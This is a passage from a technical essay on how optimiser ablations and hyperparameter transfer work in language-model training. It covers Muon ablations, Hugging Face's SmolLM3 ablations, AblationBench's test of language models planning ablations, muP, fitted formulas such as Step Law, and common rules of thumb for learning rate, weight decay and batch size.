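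The sizes of the effects support that ranking, but the figure of 70.74 is hard to interpret. Dividing by the square root of v sets the step size, so without it weights with small gradients hardly move. If the learning rate stayed near AdamW's, much of the damage may have come from tiny steps. Orthogonalisation restores a sensible step size and makes the update equally large in every direction, so the recovery to 16.86 doesn't show which of the two mattered. Dividing each momentum matrix by its overall length would separate the two effects, because it fixes the step size but leaves the update uneven across directions.

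Li and colleagues also tested the order of the operations. Applying the learning-rate scaling before the orthogonalisation gave 16.70 instead of 16.60. If M = U S V^T, then multiplying M by a positive number c gives U (cS) V^T, and exact orthogonalisation returns U V^T either way. This variant is therefore effectively Muon without scaling, so scaling improves the full recipe's result by 0.10. The improvement was the same when they added scaling before Nesterov momentum, so these two parts don't seem to interact.

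Orthogonalising the gradients before averaging them, instead of after, gave a much worse result of 23.01. This is probably because orthogonalising a single batch's gradient raises its weak directions, which are mostly noise, to full strength before averaging can cancel them.

A scaling rule that uses both dimensions of the matrix and Nesterov momentum applied after the orthogonalisation did slightly better than the original versions of those parts. Li and colleagues checked these changes on a larger transformer and on Gated DeltaNet, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. The table gives the perplexities.

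| Model | Standard Muon | New scaling | Later Nesterov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 350 million weights | 16.60 | 16.52 | 16.57 | 16.51 |
| Transformer, 1 billion weights | 13.72 | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.58 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 340 million weights | 24.26 | 24.02 | 24.12 | 24.12 |

They conclude that the two gains add up on transformers but not on Gated DeltaNet, so whether parts of an optimiser interact depends on the network's design. The evidence is thin. The Gated DeltaNet runs also used different text, sequences of 32,000 tokens, weight decay and gradient clipping, any of which might explain the difference. The missing gain, 0.010 in loss, is also close to the noise. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0027, as in the small language model measured earlier, an interaction calculated from four single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0054. Standard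 Muon on this model scores 24.26 in this comparison but 24.34 elsewhere in the study, a difference almost as large as the 0.10 gap between the new scaling alone and both changes together.

### Ablations behind a real training run

Developers of language models also use ablations to decide how to build and train their own models. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company did this for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 11 trillion tokens. The team ran over 100 ablations. Most of those on the network's design used a model with about 1.2 billion weights trained on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on eight H100 processors. The team changed one thing at a time and added each change that worked to the baseline for the next test.

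One ablation tested sharing keys and values between attention heads. These are stored numbers that each of the model's 32 heads uses to look up earlier tokens, and they take up a lot of memory when the model generates long texts. The model did about as well with 16, 8 or 4 sets of keys and values as with a separate set for every head, but clearly worse with 2 sets or 1. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the post announcing the model, reports a similar result on the 3-billion-weight model with 100 billion tokens. SmolLM3 therefore uses shared keys and values.

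Sharing keys and values removes weights, so in the smaller test the team cut the unshared model from 16 layers to 14 to keep the sizes similar. The two versions then differed in depth as well as in sharing, and another of the team's ablations suggests that depth matters. It tested using one table both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into predictions, instead of a separate table for each. A 16-layer model with one table and 1.2 billion weights matched a 16-layer model with two tables and 1.46 billion weights on all but one benchmark. It also beat a two-table model that the team had cut to 12 layers to bring it down to 1.2 billion weights. The extra layers in the key-value test may therefore have made up for some of the performance lost by sharing. Comparing designs of equal size is still the right test for a model that has to fit on a phone, but it doesn't show that sharing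 is harmless in itself.

The team also adopted document masking, although its ablation showed almost no benefit. A training sequence usually packs several unrelated documents together, and masking stops tokens in one document from attending to tokens in another. The loss curves were identical with and without masking, and the only difference in scores was a small gain on one benchmark. The team kept masking because it speeds up training on very long sequences, which they planned to do later. Hugging Face counts a change as safe if it improves the model, or if it brings some other benefit without hurting performance beyond an acceptable limit.

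Showing that a design choice does no harm requires precise measurements, because a noisy experiment will often miss a real drop in performance. The team scored the smaller models on only 1,000 questions per benchmark, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points at 50 per cent accuracy. Part of this error cancels when both models answer the same questions, but finding no difference on one benchmark still rules out only fairly large harm. The loss curve is the more sensitive check here because it averages over far more text.

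Developers of the largest models can't run many ablations at full size. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. According to Hugging Face, Kimi K2's developers ran some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion weights, half a billion of them active.

### Why the tables look the way they do

Most rows in an ablation table come from a single run because repeating the runs takes a lot of compute. The ablations for SmolLM3, some run before the main training run and some during it, took 115,200 processor hours, and the main run took 276,480. Running every ablation with three seeds would have taken 345,600 hours, more than the main run. Measuring the noise on the baseline alone, as Raffel and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise.

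Ablation tables have so many rows partly because reviewers ask for more ablations. For *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected the reviews of about 22,800 papers submitted between 2023 and 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. For 48 per cent of the papers, at least one review mentioned ablations. Using a language model to sort the reviews, they found 5,960 papers for which a reviewer had asked for a specific new ablation. In a sample of 50 of these, 41 author teams added the requested experiment in their reply or in a later version.

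By the time a reviewer asks for an ablation, the researchers have settled on their recipe and are defending it in public, so the results are unlikely to change the method. They naturally test the finished recipe by removing one part at a time, usually without retuning the rest, which makes the parts look more valuable than they are.

Published reports seldom include the variants that failed. Hugging Face complains in its guide that they "only show what worked". Tunstall, one of its authors, adds in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Researchers can leave out failures without intending to mislead. One good run is enough to show that a change can work, but showing that it can't requires searching for settings under which it might, and few people will spend that compute on an idea they have dropped.

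Leaving out the changes that failed can make a table misleading even if every number in it is correct. Suppose a team tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and compares each with a fresh baseline run. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.0038. The team keeps every change that lowers the loss by more than 0.003. About 22 changes will pass, with an average apparent gain of 0.005. In a table of those 22, every change would appear to help, while a table of all 100 would show gains and losses scattered evenly around zero.

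### A decision for one run

Teams that train models can answer that they need a good recipe for their next run, and don't need to establish a general law. This is a strong defence, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a change has a true effect d on the loss, and the team runs each version once and keeps the better one. Differences between two runs have standard deviation s_d, so the team picks the worse version with probability Phi(-d / s_d), where Phi is again the normal cumulative distribution, and loses d when it does. On average, the decision costs

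```
expected cost = d * Phi(-d / s_d)
```

With s_d at 0.0038, the team picks the right version 99.6 per cent of the time when the real gain d is 0.01. When d is 0.003, it picks the right one only 78 per cent of the time, but it loses only 0.003 by picking wrong. The average gain given up is largest when d is about three quarters of s_d, where it is 0.17 * s_d, or 0.0006. By the conversion used earlier for a model with 1.2 billion weights, less than 1 per cent more data would make up for that. Requiring statistical significance would often be worse for the team, since it would reject many small real gains.

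Hugging Face's guide recommends testing every change with ablation experiments, partly so that if the main run fails, the team can quickly identify the components it never tested.

This reasoning applies only to a team choosing for its own workload. It assumes that the small test predicts the large run and that adopting a useless change does no harm. But each change adds code to maintain and may make training less stable, like the one that diverged at 3 billion weights. Readers of a published table have different workloads and need to know whether a gain is real. A single-seed result is weak evidence of that, even if it was good enough for the team to choose a recipe.

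### How well language models plan ablations

AI agents now run many of these experiments, so it matters whether they can choose informative ones. Abramovich and Chechik tested this on 230 ablations from 83 published papers. A language model read each paper up to the end of the method section and proposed five ablations, and a panel of three models judged which proposals matched ablations in the paper. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, proposed 52 per cent of the published ablations, and 35 per cent of its proposals matched one. On the harder task of predicting which missing ablations reviewers would ask for, it identified 37 per cent.

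Ten doctoral students in machine learning each did the same task on one paper. Their F1 score, which combines the share of ablations found with the share of proposals that matched, was 0.66, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. Much of the students' advantage came from being selective, since a larger share of their proposals matched. They probably chose topics they knew, since they picked their papers from a list of 15. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.4, so the gap may have narrowed.

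The models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a sensible replacement, and they often suggested varying a hyperparameter instead of replacing the component. *ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in an earlier test, where models had to design an ablation for one named component of a language-processing paper. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5. Designs by human experts averaged 4.80, and those by the best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11. The model lost the most points on faithfulness, because its designs sometimes contradicted the paper's own set-up. An automatic judge gave it 4.85 for faithfulness where the experts gave it 4.00, so language models can't yet reliably check such plans either.

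AblationBench scores a model on whether it proposes the ablations a paper reported, which may not be the most informative ones. Abramovich and Chechik checked this on 21 of the papers. Of GPT-5.4's 105 proposals, 58 matched an ablation in the paper and only 7 others seemed valuable, so the papers already covered most of the model's good ideas. But a model gets no credit for proposing to rerun the full recipe with new seeds, retune after removing a part or test two parts together, unless the paper happens to describe such an experiment as an ablation. A model could get a perfect score by proposing only the one-at-a-time ablations that researchers already report.

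## Whether settings found on small models carry over to large ones

Most of the sweeps and ablations described so far used models small enough to train many times. Developers usually train a model with hundreds of billions of weights only once, so they have to get its settings from small runs done beforehand, called proxy runs.

In the simplest case the value itself carries over, and the learning rate that is best for the small proxy model is also best for the large one. When the value doesn't carry over, a formula still may, so that theory or small runs can predict how the best learning rate changes with size. For instance, the best learning rate might halve every time the network's width doubles. A developer choosing between two optimisers or designs needs the ranking to carry over, so that the better method on the proxy is also better at full size. The ranking of two optimisers can change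 as the model grows, even if their best learning rates are perfectly predictable.

### Why the learning rate must fall with width

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) derive such a formula from theory in *Tensor Programs V*. A network's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. They work out how the starting weights and learning rates must change with width so that a training step changes every layer's output by about the same amount in a narrow network as in a wide one. They call these rules maximal update parametrisation, or muP.

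Take a hidden layer with n inputs x and n outputs y:

```
y_i = sum over j of W_ij * x_j
```

For one training example, the gradient for the weight W_ij is d_i * x_j, where d_i is how fast the loss rises with y_i. Adam divides out the gradient's size, so its first step moves every weight by almost exactly lr:

```
change in W_ij = -lr * sign(d_i) * sign(x_j)

change in y_i  = -lr * sign(d_i) * sum over j of |x_j|
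               = -lr * sign(d_i) * n * (average of |x_j|)
```

All n terms of the sum have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the average of |x_j| is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.001. With a width of 512, one step changes each output by 0.41. With a width of 1,024, the change doubles to 0.82, and halving the learning rate to 0.0005 brings it back to 0.41. The learning rate must therefore fall as 1/n to keep the change constant as the width n grows.

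The starting weights, by contrast, have random signs, so the n terms mostly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of n. Starting weights of typical size 1/sqrt(n) therefore give outputs of about the same size at any width. If the learning rate stays fixed as the network widens, the changes that updates make to the outputs outgrow the starting outputs, until training becomes unstable.

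Later steps use different examples, so the signs no longer match perfectly, but the sum still grows in proportion to n as long as the updates remain correlated with the inputs.

The embedding table looks up one vector per token and doesn't sum over n terms, so its learning rate stays constant as n grows. The output layer does sum over n terms and needs a learning rate proportional to 1/n, along with smaller starting weights. A single learning rate therefore can't suit every layer of a wide model, because one low enough for the hidden layers would barely train the embeddings.

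The 1/n rule applies only to Adam and similar methods. For a square matrix, multiplying an input x by Muon's update U V^T leaves its length unchanged, so one step changes the outputs by about lr times the size of the inputs at any width. Plain Muon therefore needs no correction for width. Moonshot's version multiplies the update by the square root of the larger dimension, so it would need a learning rate that falls as 1/sqrt(n).

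### Tuning a GPT-3-like model through a proxy

Yang and colleagues tested muP on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096, trained on 300 billion tokens. Their proxy had the same depth but a width of 256, which gave it about 40 million weights. They ran a random search over six settings, including the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights. It took 350 runs of 4 billion tokens and 117 runs of 16 billion, and 101 of the 467 runs diverged. The computation for a token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the search cost

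```
40 million * (350 * 4 billion + 117 * 16 billion)
-------------------------------------------------  =  0.065
            6.7 billion * 300 billion
```

or about 7 per cent of the cost of the main run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. Its benchmark scores were close to those of the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights.

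The comparison has several flaws. The rerun used a different encoding of token positions by mistake. The researchers also trained the rerun in 16-bit arithmetic but the new model in 32-bit, because the new model had diverged repeatedly in 16-bit, where some of its gradients were too small for the format. Nobody swept settings at 6.7 billion weights, so the result shows that the transferred settings were good but not how close they were to the best.

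A smaller experiment on translation gives a better measure of the gap between tuning on a small model and tuning the large one directly. With the same total computation, the researchers could try 5 random configurations on a model with 40 million weights or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median BLEU score was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 with direct tuning, and the proxy's advantage was larger among the searches that turned out worst. For the same number of configurations, direct tuning did slightly better but took far more computation. When they copied the proxy's settings without the muP rules, training diverged.

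Small proxy models are useful because, as width increases, the best settings stop changing well before the loss does. Tuning a narrow network can therefore identify a good learning rate for a wide one, even though the narrow network is a much worse model. Yang and colleagues say that theory doesn't explain why this happens.

### Depth, run length and weight decay

The derivation covers only width. In small experiments, Yang and colleagues found that learning rates also carried over roughly across depth, batch size, sequence length and run length, if the proxy model was not too small (for example, at least 256 wide, 4 layers deep and trained for 5,000 steps). The best scale for the starting weights did not carry over across depth. Yang and colleagues did not expect weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to carry over either, because the right amount of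 regularisation also depends on the amount of data.

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, questioned the assumption that updates stay correlated with the inputs. Without correlation, the n terms would partly cancel and the learning rate would need to fall only as 1/sqrt(n), so doubling the width would multiply it by 0.71 instead of 0.5. They trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion weights and measured the correlation during training. Their measurements suggest that the theory sets the learning rate lower than necessary in some cases.

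For Adam, however, the best recipe the researchers found still used learning rates proportional to 1/n for the hidden and output layers and a rate independent of n for the embeddings. It combined these rates with ordinary starting weights and outperformed muP. Every parametrisation in the study could carry settings over to larger models, given suitable rates for each layer, which contradicts the earlier argument by Yang and colleagues that only muP can. The researchers still had to tune the constants in front of the rates, which they did on small models.

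They also found that Adam's eps has to change with model width. Under muP, hidden-layer gradients shrink in proportion to 1/width, so gradients of 10^-7 at a width of 256 would be about 6 * 10^-9 at 4,096. That is below the usual eps of 10^-8, so Adam would start to behave like SGD with momentum, as explained earlier.

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) extends the rules to the other dimensions. The table gives the paper's rules for the hidden layers when one dimension grows by a factor of k.

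| What grows by k | Learning rate | Weight decay | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | divide by k | multiply by k | smaller starting weights |
| Depth | same | same | divide each block's contribution by k |
| Number of steps, same batch size | divide by sqrt(k) | divide by sqrt(k) | averaging times k times as long |

The weight-decay rules keep the total shrinkage of the weights over a run constant. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction lr * wd. When width grows by a factor of k, lr is divided by k and wd is multiplied by k, so the product doesn't change. When a run has k times as many steps, the product is divided by k, so the total stays the same. The depth rule in the table is one of several that worked in the tests. For a model k times as deep, another rule divides both each block's contribution and the learning rate by sqrt(k).

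The run-length rule rests mainly on experiment. With the batch size fixed, the best learning rate fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/sqrt(k), where k is the run length. The researchers also tried 4,842 learning-rate schedules on a model with 121 million weights, at five run lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one.

To test the whole set of rules, the researchers tuned a model with 50 million weights on 1.6 billion tokens and transferred the settings to one with 7.2 billion weights and 143 billion tokens. They did this both with a single set of hyperparameters and with separate values for each type of layer. The single set needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate values on the small model, and 1.32 times as much on the large one. The researchers can't tell whether the advantage shrank because the settings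 transferred imperfectly or because separate values help less in very large models anyway.

The size of the proxy model made a small difference. A model with 483 million weights had a slightly higher final loss when trained at a learning rate chosen on a model with 58 million weights, while a rate chosen on one with 136 million did practically no harm.

### Fitting a formula to small sweeps

Developers can also do without the theory. They sweep the settings at several small sizes, fit a curve to the best values and extrapolate it to the size of the large run. They usually fit a power law because it becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

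The formula in DeepSeek LLM, a 2024 report from DeepSeek, uses only the total computation C. It makes the best learning rate proportional to C^(-0.125) and the best batch size proportional to C^0.327. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, fitted a formula that treats the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D separately. They trained 3,700 language models, which took nearly a million processor hours, and obtained what they call Step Law:

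```
learning rate = 1.79 * N^(-0.713) * D^0.307
batch size    = 0.58 * D^0.571     (in tokens)
```

For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. DeepSeek's formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0008, assuming each token takes six operations per weight. The researchers held back this case for testing and trained 120 models on it. The next table shows the results for Step Law and three older formulas. The middle column shows how each formula would change the learning rate for a model with four times as many weights and the same data.

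| Formula | Learning rate proportional to | Four times the weights | Loss above the best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | C^(-0.125) | × 0.84 | 0.93% |
| Bjorck and colleagues (Microsoft) | N^(-0.23) * D^(-0.32) | × 0.73 | 0.93% |
| Porian and colleagues | N^(-0.36) | × 0.61 | 0.37% |
| Step Law | N^(-0.713) * D^0.307 | × 0.37 | 0.09% |

The test favours Step Law because it uses the same code, data and schedule as the runs behind the formula. Every Step Law run lowered the learning rate to 0.00001 by the end, while many recipes stop at a tenth of the peak. In the researchers' own comparison, the best peak rate was lower when the schedule stopped at a tenth. An older formula fitted under that schedule could therefore be right for its own set-up and still do worse in this test. According to *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), Step Law predicts only the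 peak rate, for the one schedule it was fitted on.

The test also didn't extrapolate far. The largest model had 1 billion weights, less than twice as many as the next largest, which had 540 million.

Wen and colleagues allow for a value that levels off. For each hyperparameter h whose best value shifted with size, they fitted

```
h = a * N^(-A) * D^(-B) + b
```

to the best values from 12 settings, three model sizes at four data-to-model ratios. The constant b is the level that h approaches as models and datasets grow. As reported earlier, the predicted AdamW settings came within 0.003 of the best loss from a full sweep at 1.2 billion weights. They made this check for one optimiser at one data-to-model ratio. The 1.2-billion-weight runs with Muon, and those on up to eight times as much data, relied on the formula without a sweep to confirm it.

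The formula's four constants were fitted to 12 data points, each the best of a short list of candidate values, so the exponents are uncertain. This uncertainty matters little for a short extrapolation. If the exponent A is wrong by 0.1, the power-law part is off by 9 per cent when N grows 2.3 times, as it did here, but by a factor of 2 when N grows a thousand times. The exponents of Step Law and the Microsoft formula differ by 0.48, which amounts to a factor of 28 over the same thousandfold range.

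### Derived rules against fitted ones

Li and colleagues object that muP doesn't cover the amount or kind of data, the network's design or the best batch size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues have since added rules for run length and batch size, but developers can't use either rule to find the best batch size. The rules are also based on only one dataset and one schedule shape.

The main objection to fitted formulas, raised by Everett and colleagues, is that different layers need learning rates that change with width at different speeds. The mismatch may be too slight to notice at small sizes and then grow until it ruins a large run, and a curve fitted to small runs doesn't predict this. A fitted formula for a single learning rate also can't do better than the best single rate, which in wide networks is a compromise between layers. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, a transformer of width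 8,192 did worse under the ordinary parametrisation than under muP, even with its learning rate tuned.

The two approaches give different numbers too. Doubling a network's width at the same depth roughly quadruples its weights. The derivation then halves the hidden layers' learning rate, while Step Law multiplies the overall rate by 0.37. When the data doubles, the learning rate even moves in opposite directions. Step Law raises it by 24 per cent and the batch size by 49 per cent, while the rules of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, for the same change in batch size, lower the learning rate by 14 per cent. One possible reason is that Step Law's runs kept weight decay and Adam's averaging times fixed, while the other rules change them along with the learning rate. Another is that the loss is nearly flat around the best settings, which makes them hard to locate exactly. A sweep at two amounts of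 data, with and without those extra changes, would separate the explanations.

Fitted formulas seem to be the more common choice for large models. Wen and colleagues call power-law fits common practice and cite work by DeepSeek and Moonshot. The rescaling of Muon's updates by Moonshot, Nvidia and DeepSeek, described earlier, carries settings from AdamW to Muon at the same model size, so it works only if the AdamW settings were already good.

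None of these formulas covers changing the batch size during training, as some recent models have done. Srivastava (2025) notes in *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* that Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 both increased the batch size partway through training, while Step Law predicts one batch size for the whole run.

### When a ranking doesn't carry over

Srivastava's account of the nanoGPT speedrun reports that weight decay improved Muon in Moonshot's long runs, but that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the speedrun, which trains its model for only a few minutes. Weight decay slows early progress but adds stability later, and a very short run ends before that benefit appears. A developer who relied on the speedrun alone would have dropped a component that helps in long runs. A variant that shrinks a weight only when the current update would make it larger improved the speedrun record.

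An optimiser's advantage can also change with model size. In the benchmark of Wen and colleagues, Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as models grew. Researchers often model the fall in loss with model size as a power law, N^(-alpha), and assume that alpha depends only on the network and the data. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) found that alpha also depends on the optimiser in random-feature regression, a simplified problem in which only the last layer of a network learns. Optimisers that transform the gradient had a larger alpha, so their advantage should grow with size. Ramani and Jain leave open whether this result applies to language models, where Wen and colleagues measured the opposite.

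*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) assumes that the exponents are the same for every optimiser:

```
loss = A * (rN * N)^(-alpha) + B * (rD * D)^(-beta) + E
```

Each new optimiser gets only two numbers of its own, rN and rD. An rD of 1.3 means that one token under the new optimiser is worth 1.3 tokens under the reference optimiser. The exponents are shared because A and alpha are hard to tell apart. A larger A with a larger alpha can fit a narrow range of sizes almost equally well but give very different predictions for a large model. Sharing the exponents makes the fit more stable but rules out the effect that Ramani and Jain found. The same instability may also affect Wen and colleagues' prediction for Muon at 7 billion weights, which rests on only 16 runs.

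### Instabilities that appear only at scale

Large models sometimes diverge at settings that work well on small ones. Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, studied two faults that developers of large models had reported. In one, the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, grow very large. In the other, the raw outputs that the network converts to probabilities drift. The loss doesn't prevent this, because adding the same number to all the outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged.

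Both faults appeared in small models when the researchers raised the learning rate. The remedies developers had used on large models worked equally well on the small ones. The calculation for hidden layers may explain why a high learning rate can reproduce problems seen in larger models. A step changes a layer's outputs in proportion to lr * n, so a network of width 256 at 16 times the learning rate has updates as large, relative to its outputs, as one of width 4,096 at the original rate.

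Yang and colleagues used the same idea to diagnose a fault. Some of their networks of width 8,192 diverged in the middle of training. They converted the settings to equivalent ones for a network of width 256, which also diverged, and traced the cause to exploding attention scores. They later confirmed this cause in the large network. In another project, a language model with 6 billion weights kept failing. A smaller version with 100 million weights failed in the same way, and a random search on that version found settings that fixed the fault.

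A developer can therefore test a recipe for some faults before the main run by training a proxy at a learning rate raised in line with the planned width. Wortsman and colleagues also describe two cases in which the growth of activations or gradients across small models predicted an instability before it appeared. These tests catch only faults that depend on the size of the updates or that show a trend at small scale. They would probably miss a numerical fault like the one in the 6.7-billion-weight model, where gradients became too small for 16-bit arithmetic, or a fault that takes more steps to develop than the proxy run has.

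## What rules of thumb establish

Most people who train a network start from values that others have used, such as a learning rate of 0.0003 for Adam or a weight decay of 0.1, instead of first running proxy models or fitting formulas. They also follow advice such as "double the batch, double the learning rate". They usually learn these rules of thumb as one short sentence, without the experiments behind them.

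### The parts of a complete rule

A rule of thumb makes a claim that trials could confirm or refute. For tasks of a given kind, under a given protocol, the recommended value v comes within some margin of the best result found:

```
loss(task, v) - best loss found(task) <= margin,   for every task of that kind
```

Rules of thumb usually give an optimiser and a value but omit the kind of task, the protocol, the margin and the search behind the "best found" result. Li and colleagues list eight parts of the protocol that have changed the conclusions of recent optimiser studies: model size, batch size, run length, data-to-model ratio, schedule, warm-up, weight decay and tuning budget. A weak search also makes a rule look better than it is, because almost any default will perform about as well as the best of three poor trials.

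Advice also seldom says what should happen to the other settings. Wen and colleagues do so explicitly. They call a configuration approximately optimal if its loss is within 0.0064 of the best they found for that model size and amount of data. A setting is insensitive to scale if one value of it appears in an approximately optimal configuration for every combination of model size and amount of data, with the other settings free to change. By this test, AdamW, which has the most rules of thumb, had more sensitive settings than any other optimiser in the study.

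Success on a benchmark is also weaker evidence for a default when the benchmark has few tasks. If a default fails on a share p of all tasks, it will pass all n randomly chosen tasks with probability (1 - p)^n. A default that fails on 31 per cent of tasks would therefore pass a benchmark of eight workloads about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 tasks without a failure. The real uncertainty is larger, because benchmark tasks are not drawn at random from those a user might meet.

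### Adam's learning rate of 0.0003

Adam's inventors suggested a default learning rate of 0.001. A lower value, 0.0003, became famous in 2016, when the researcher Andrej Karpathy posted on Twitter that it was the best learning rate for Adam. He then explained that this was a joke. In the post, he did not specify a network, batch size or schedule, or how much better 0.0003 was than other values.

A learning rate of 0.0003 is far too low for small language models. Wen and colleagues found that the best AdamW rates for models of 130 to 520 million weights were between 0.004 and 0.008, which is 13 to 27 times higher. Larger models need lower rates, so 0.0003 may be about right for some of them. Step Law, the fitted formula from the previous section, gives 0.0003 for a model of about 19 billion weights with 20 training tokens per weight, though that model is far larger than those used to fit the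 formula. If the best rate changes with size, a fixed number can be right at only one size for a given recipe.

The final losses from two of the AdamW sweeps suggest why people keep using a rate that is too low.

| Learning rate | 300 million weights | 520 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 3.272 | 3.110 |
| 0.008 | 3.264 | 7.837 |
| 0.016 | 7.760 | 7.756 |

A loss above 7 means training broke down. For the smaller model, halving the best learning rate raises the loss by 0.008, and doubling it makes training break down. Someone who trains at 0.0003 therefore sees the loss fall smoothly, even if a better rate would have reached the same loss with half the data.

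### Weight decay of 0.1

The effect of a weight decay of 0.1 depends on the update rule. In the usual form of AdamW, it shrinks the weights by 0.08 per cent per step at a learning rate of 0.008. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original version, it would shrink them by 10 per cent per step at the schedule's peak.

Wen and colleagues found that AdamW does best with a weight decay of about 0.1, Lion with about 0.6 and Kron with about 0.5. Multiplying each weight decay by its optimiser's learning rate removes most of the difference between AdamW and Lion. The table uses their best configurations for runs at 20 tokens per weight.

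| Optimiser and model size | Learning rate | Weight decay | Shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 130 and 300 million | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.08% |
| AdamW, 520 million | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.08% |
| Lion, 300 million | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.06% |
| Lion, 520 million | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.07% |

Lion moves every weight by exactly the learning rate, while Moonshot measured AdamW's typical movement at only 0.2 to 0.4 times the learning rate. Lion therefore needs a lower learning rate, and with it a higher decay to shrink the weights equally fast. Fixing the shrinkage at 0.06 to 0.08 per cent per step would fit all four rows, while fixing the decay at 0.1 fits only the first. Lion's best configuration at 130 million weights seems to be an exception, with a shrinkage of 0.14 per cent, but halving its learning rate gave an equally good loss.

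A poorly chosen weight decay raises the loss much more for some optimisers than for others. At 520 million weights, AdamW's loss was 0.025 higher with a decay of 0.1 than with 0.2, about four times the margin of Wen and colleagues. Doubling the data lowers that model's loss by 0.087, so using the default of 0.1 is equivalent to losing roughly a fifth of the data. With no decay, the run broke down. Lion was much less sensitive, as any decay between 0.4 and 0.9 gave a loss within 0.004 of the best at that size.

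For AdamW, a weight decay of "about 0.1" is also just the best of three values, since the published sweeps tested only 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A value of 0.05 might have been better, especially in long runs, because the rules of Mlodozeniec and colleagues would lower the decay as the number of steps grows. Long runs did need some decay. At 130 million weights, leaving it out worsened the result by 0.016 in the shortest run and by 0.048 in one with eight times the data.

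### Raising the learning rate with the batch size

Scaling rules recommend a change to a setting when something else changes. The best known comes from Goyal and colleagues, who in 2017 advised multiplying the learning rate by k when the batch grows k times. For SGD, the reason is simple. Taking k steps on small batches with gradients g1 to gk changes the weights by the first amount below, and taking one step on the combined batch changes them by the second:

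```
k small steps:   -lr  * (g1 + g2 + ... + gk)
one large step:  -lr' * (g1 + g2 + ... + gk) / k
```

Under the linear scaling rule, the learning rate is multiplied by k when the batch size is multiplied by k. One step on the large batch then gives nearly the same update as k steps on small batches, provided that the gradient hardly changes over the small steps. Goyal and colleagues trained a residual network on ImageNet in an hour with 8,192 images per batch and a learning rate of 3.2, and matched the accuracy they got with 256 images and a rate of 0.1. They needed to warm up the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data, and accuracy fell with batches much larger than 8,192. The short version of the rule omits both the warm-up and the limit on batch size.

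In 2022, Malladi and colleagues derived a different rule for Adam, in which the learning rate grows by a factor of sqrt(k) when the batch size grows by a factor of k. When the gradient is mostly noise, sqrt(v) is about as large as the noise, which shrinks by a factor of sqrt(k) with the larger batch. Dividing by sqrt(v) therefore makes the useful part of each step sqrt(k) times larger. One large-batch step has to replace k small-batch steps, so the learning rate must supply the remaining factor of sqrt(k). Khona and colleagues use the same formula as a heuristic, but this derivation gives a better reason for applying it to Adam.

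The full rule also multiplies 1 - beta by k for both of Adam's averages, so that they cover the same number of examples as before. For a batch four times as large, beta1 falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and beta2 from 0.98 to 0.92, while the learning rate doubles and eps halves. People usually quote only the learning rate part.

In the broadest test of such rules, Shallue and colleagues (2019) retuned the learning rate at each batch size on a range of workloads. Neither the linear nor the square-root rule held across all of them. Both derivations fail once the batch is so large that noise no longer limits training, or once the higher learning rate makes training unstable. The batch size at which this happens depends on the workload.

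The sweeps of Wen and colleagues support the general direction of the scaling rules, which lower the learning rate for smaller batches. On the model with 520 million weights, a learning rate of 0.004 worked with 256 sequences per batch but failed with 128. The square-root rule would have lowered the rate to 0.0028, a value they did not try. Given the results of Shallue and colleagues, a scaling rule is useful for choosing the middle of a new search, but the search is still necessary.

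### Advice about procedure

Procedural advice, such as "tune the learning rate first", implies that following the procedure will get closer to the best result than using the same tuning budget another way. This is harder to test than a recommended default value, because the test has to repeat whole searches.

The AlgoPerf sweeps and the nine-task study by Prabhu Teja S and colleagues both support tuning the learning rate first, but it isn't safe to tune only that. For a model with 300 million weights, trained on batches of 128 sequences, AdamW's best learning rate of 0.008 worked with a 2,000-step warm-up but failed with a 1,000-step one. Anyone who tuned the learning rate with the shorter warm-up would have rejected 0.008 and might never have retried it.

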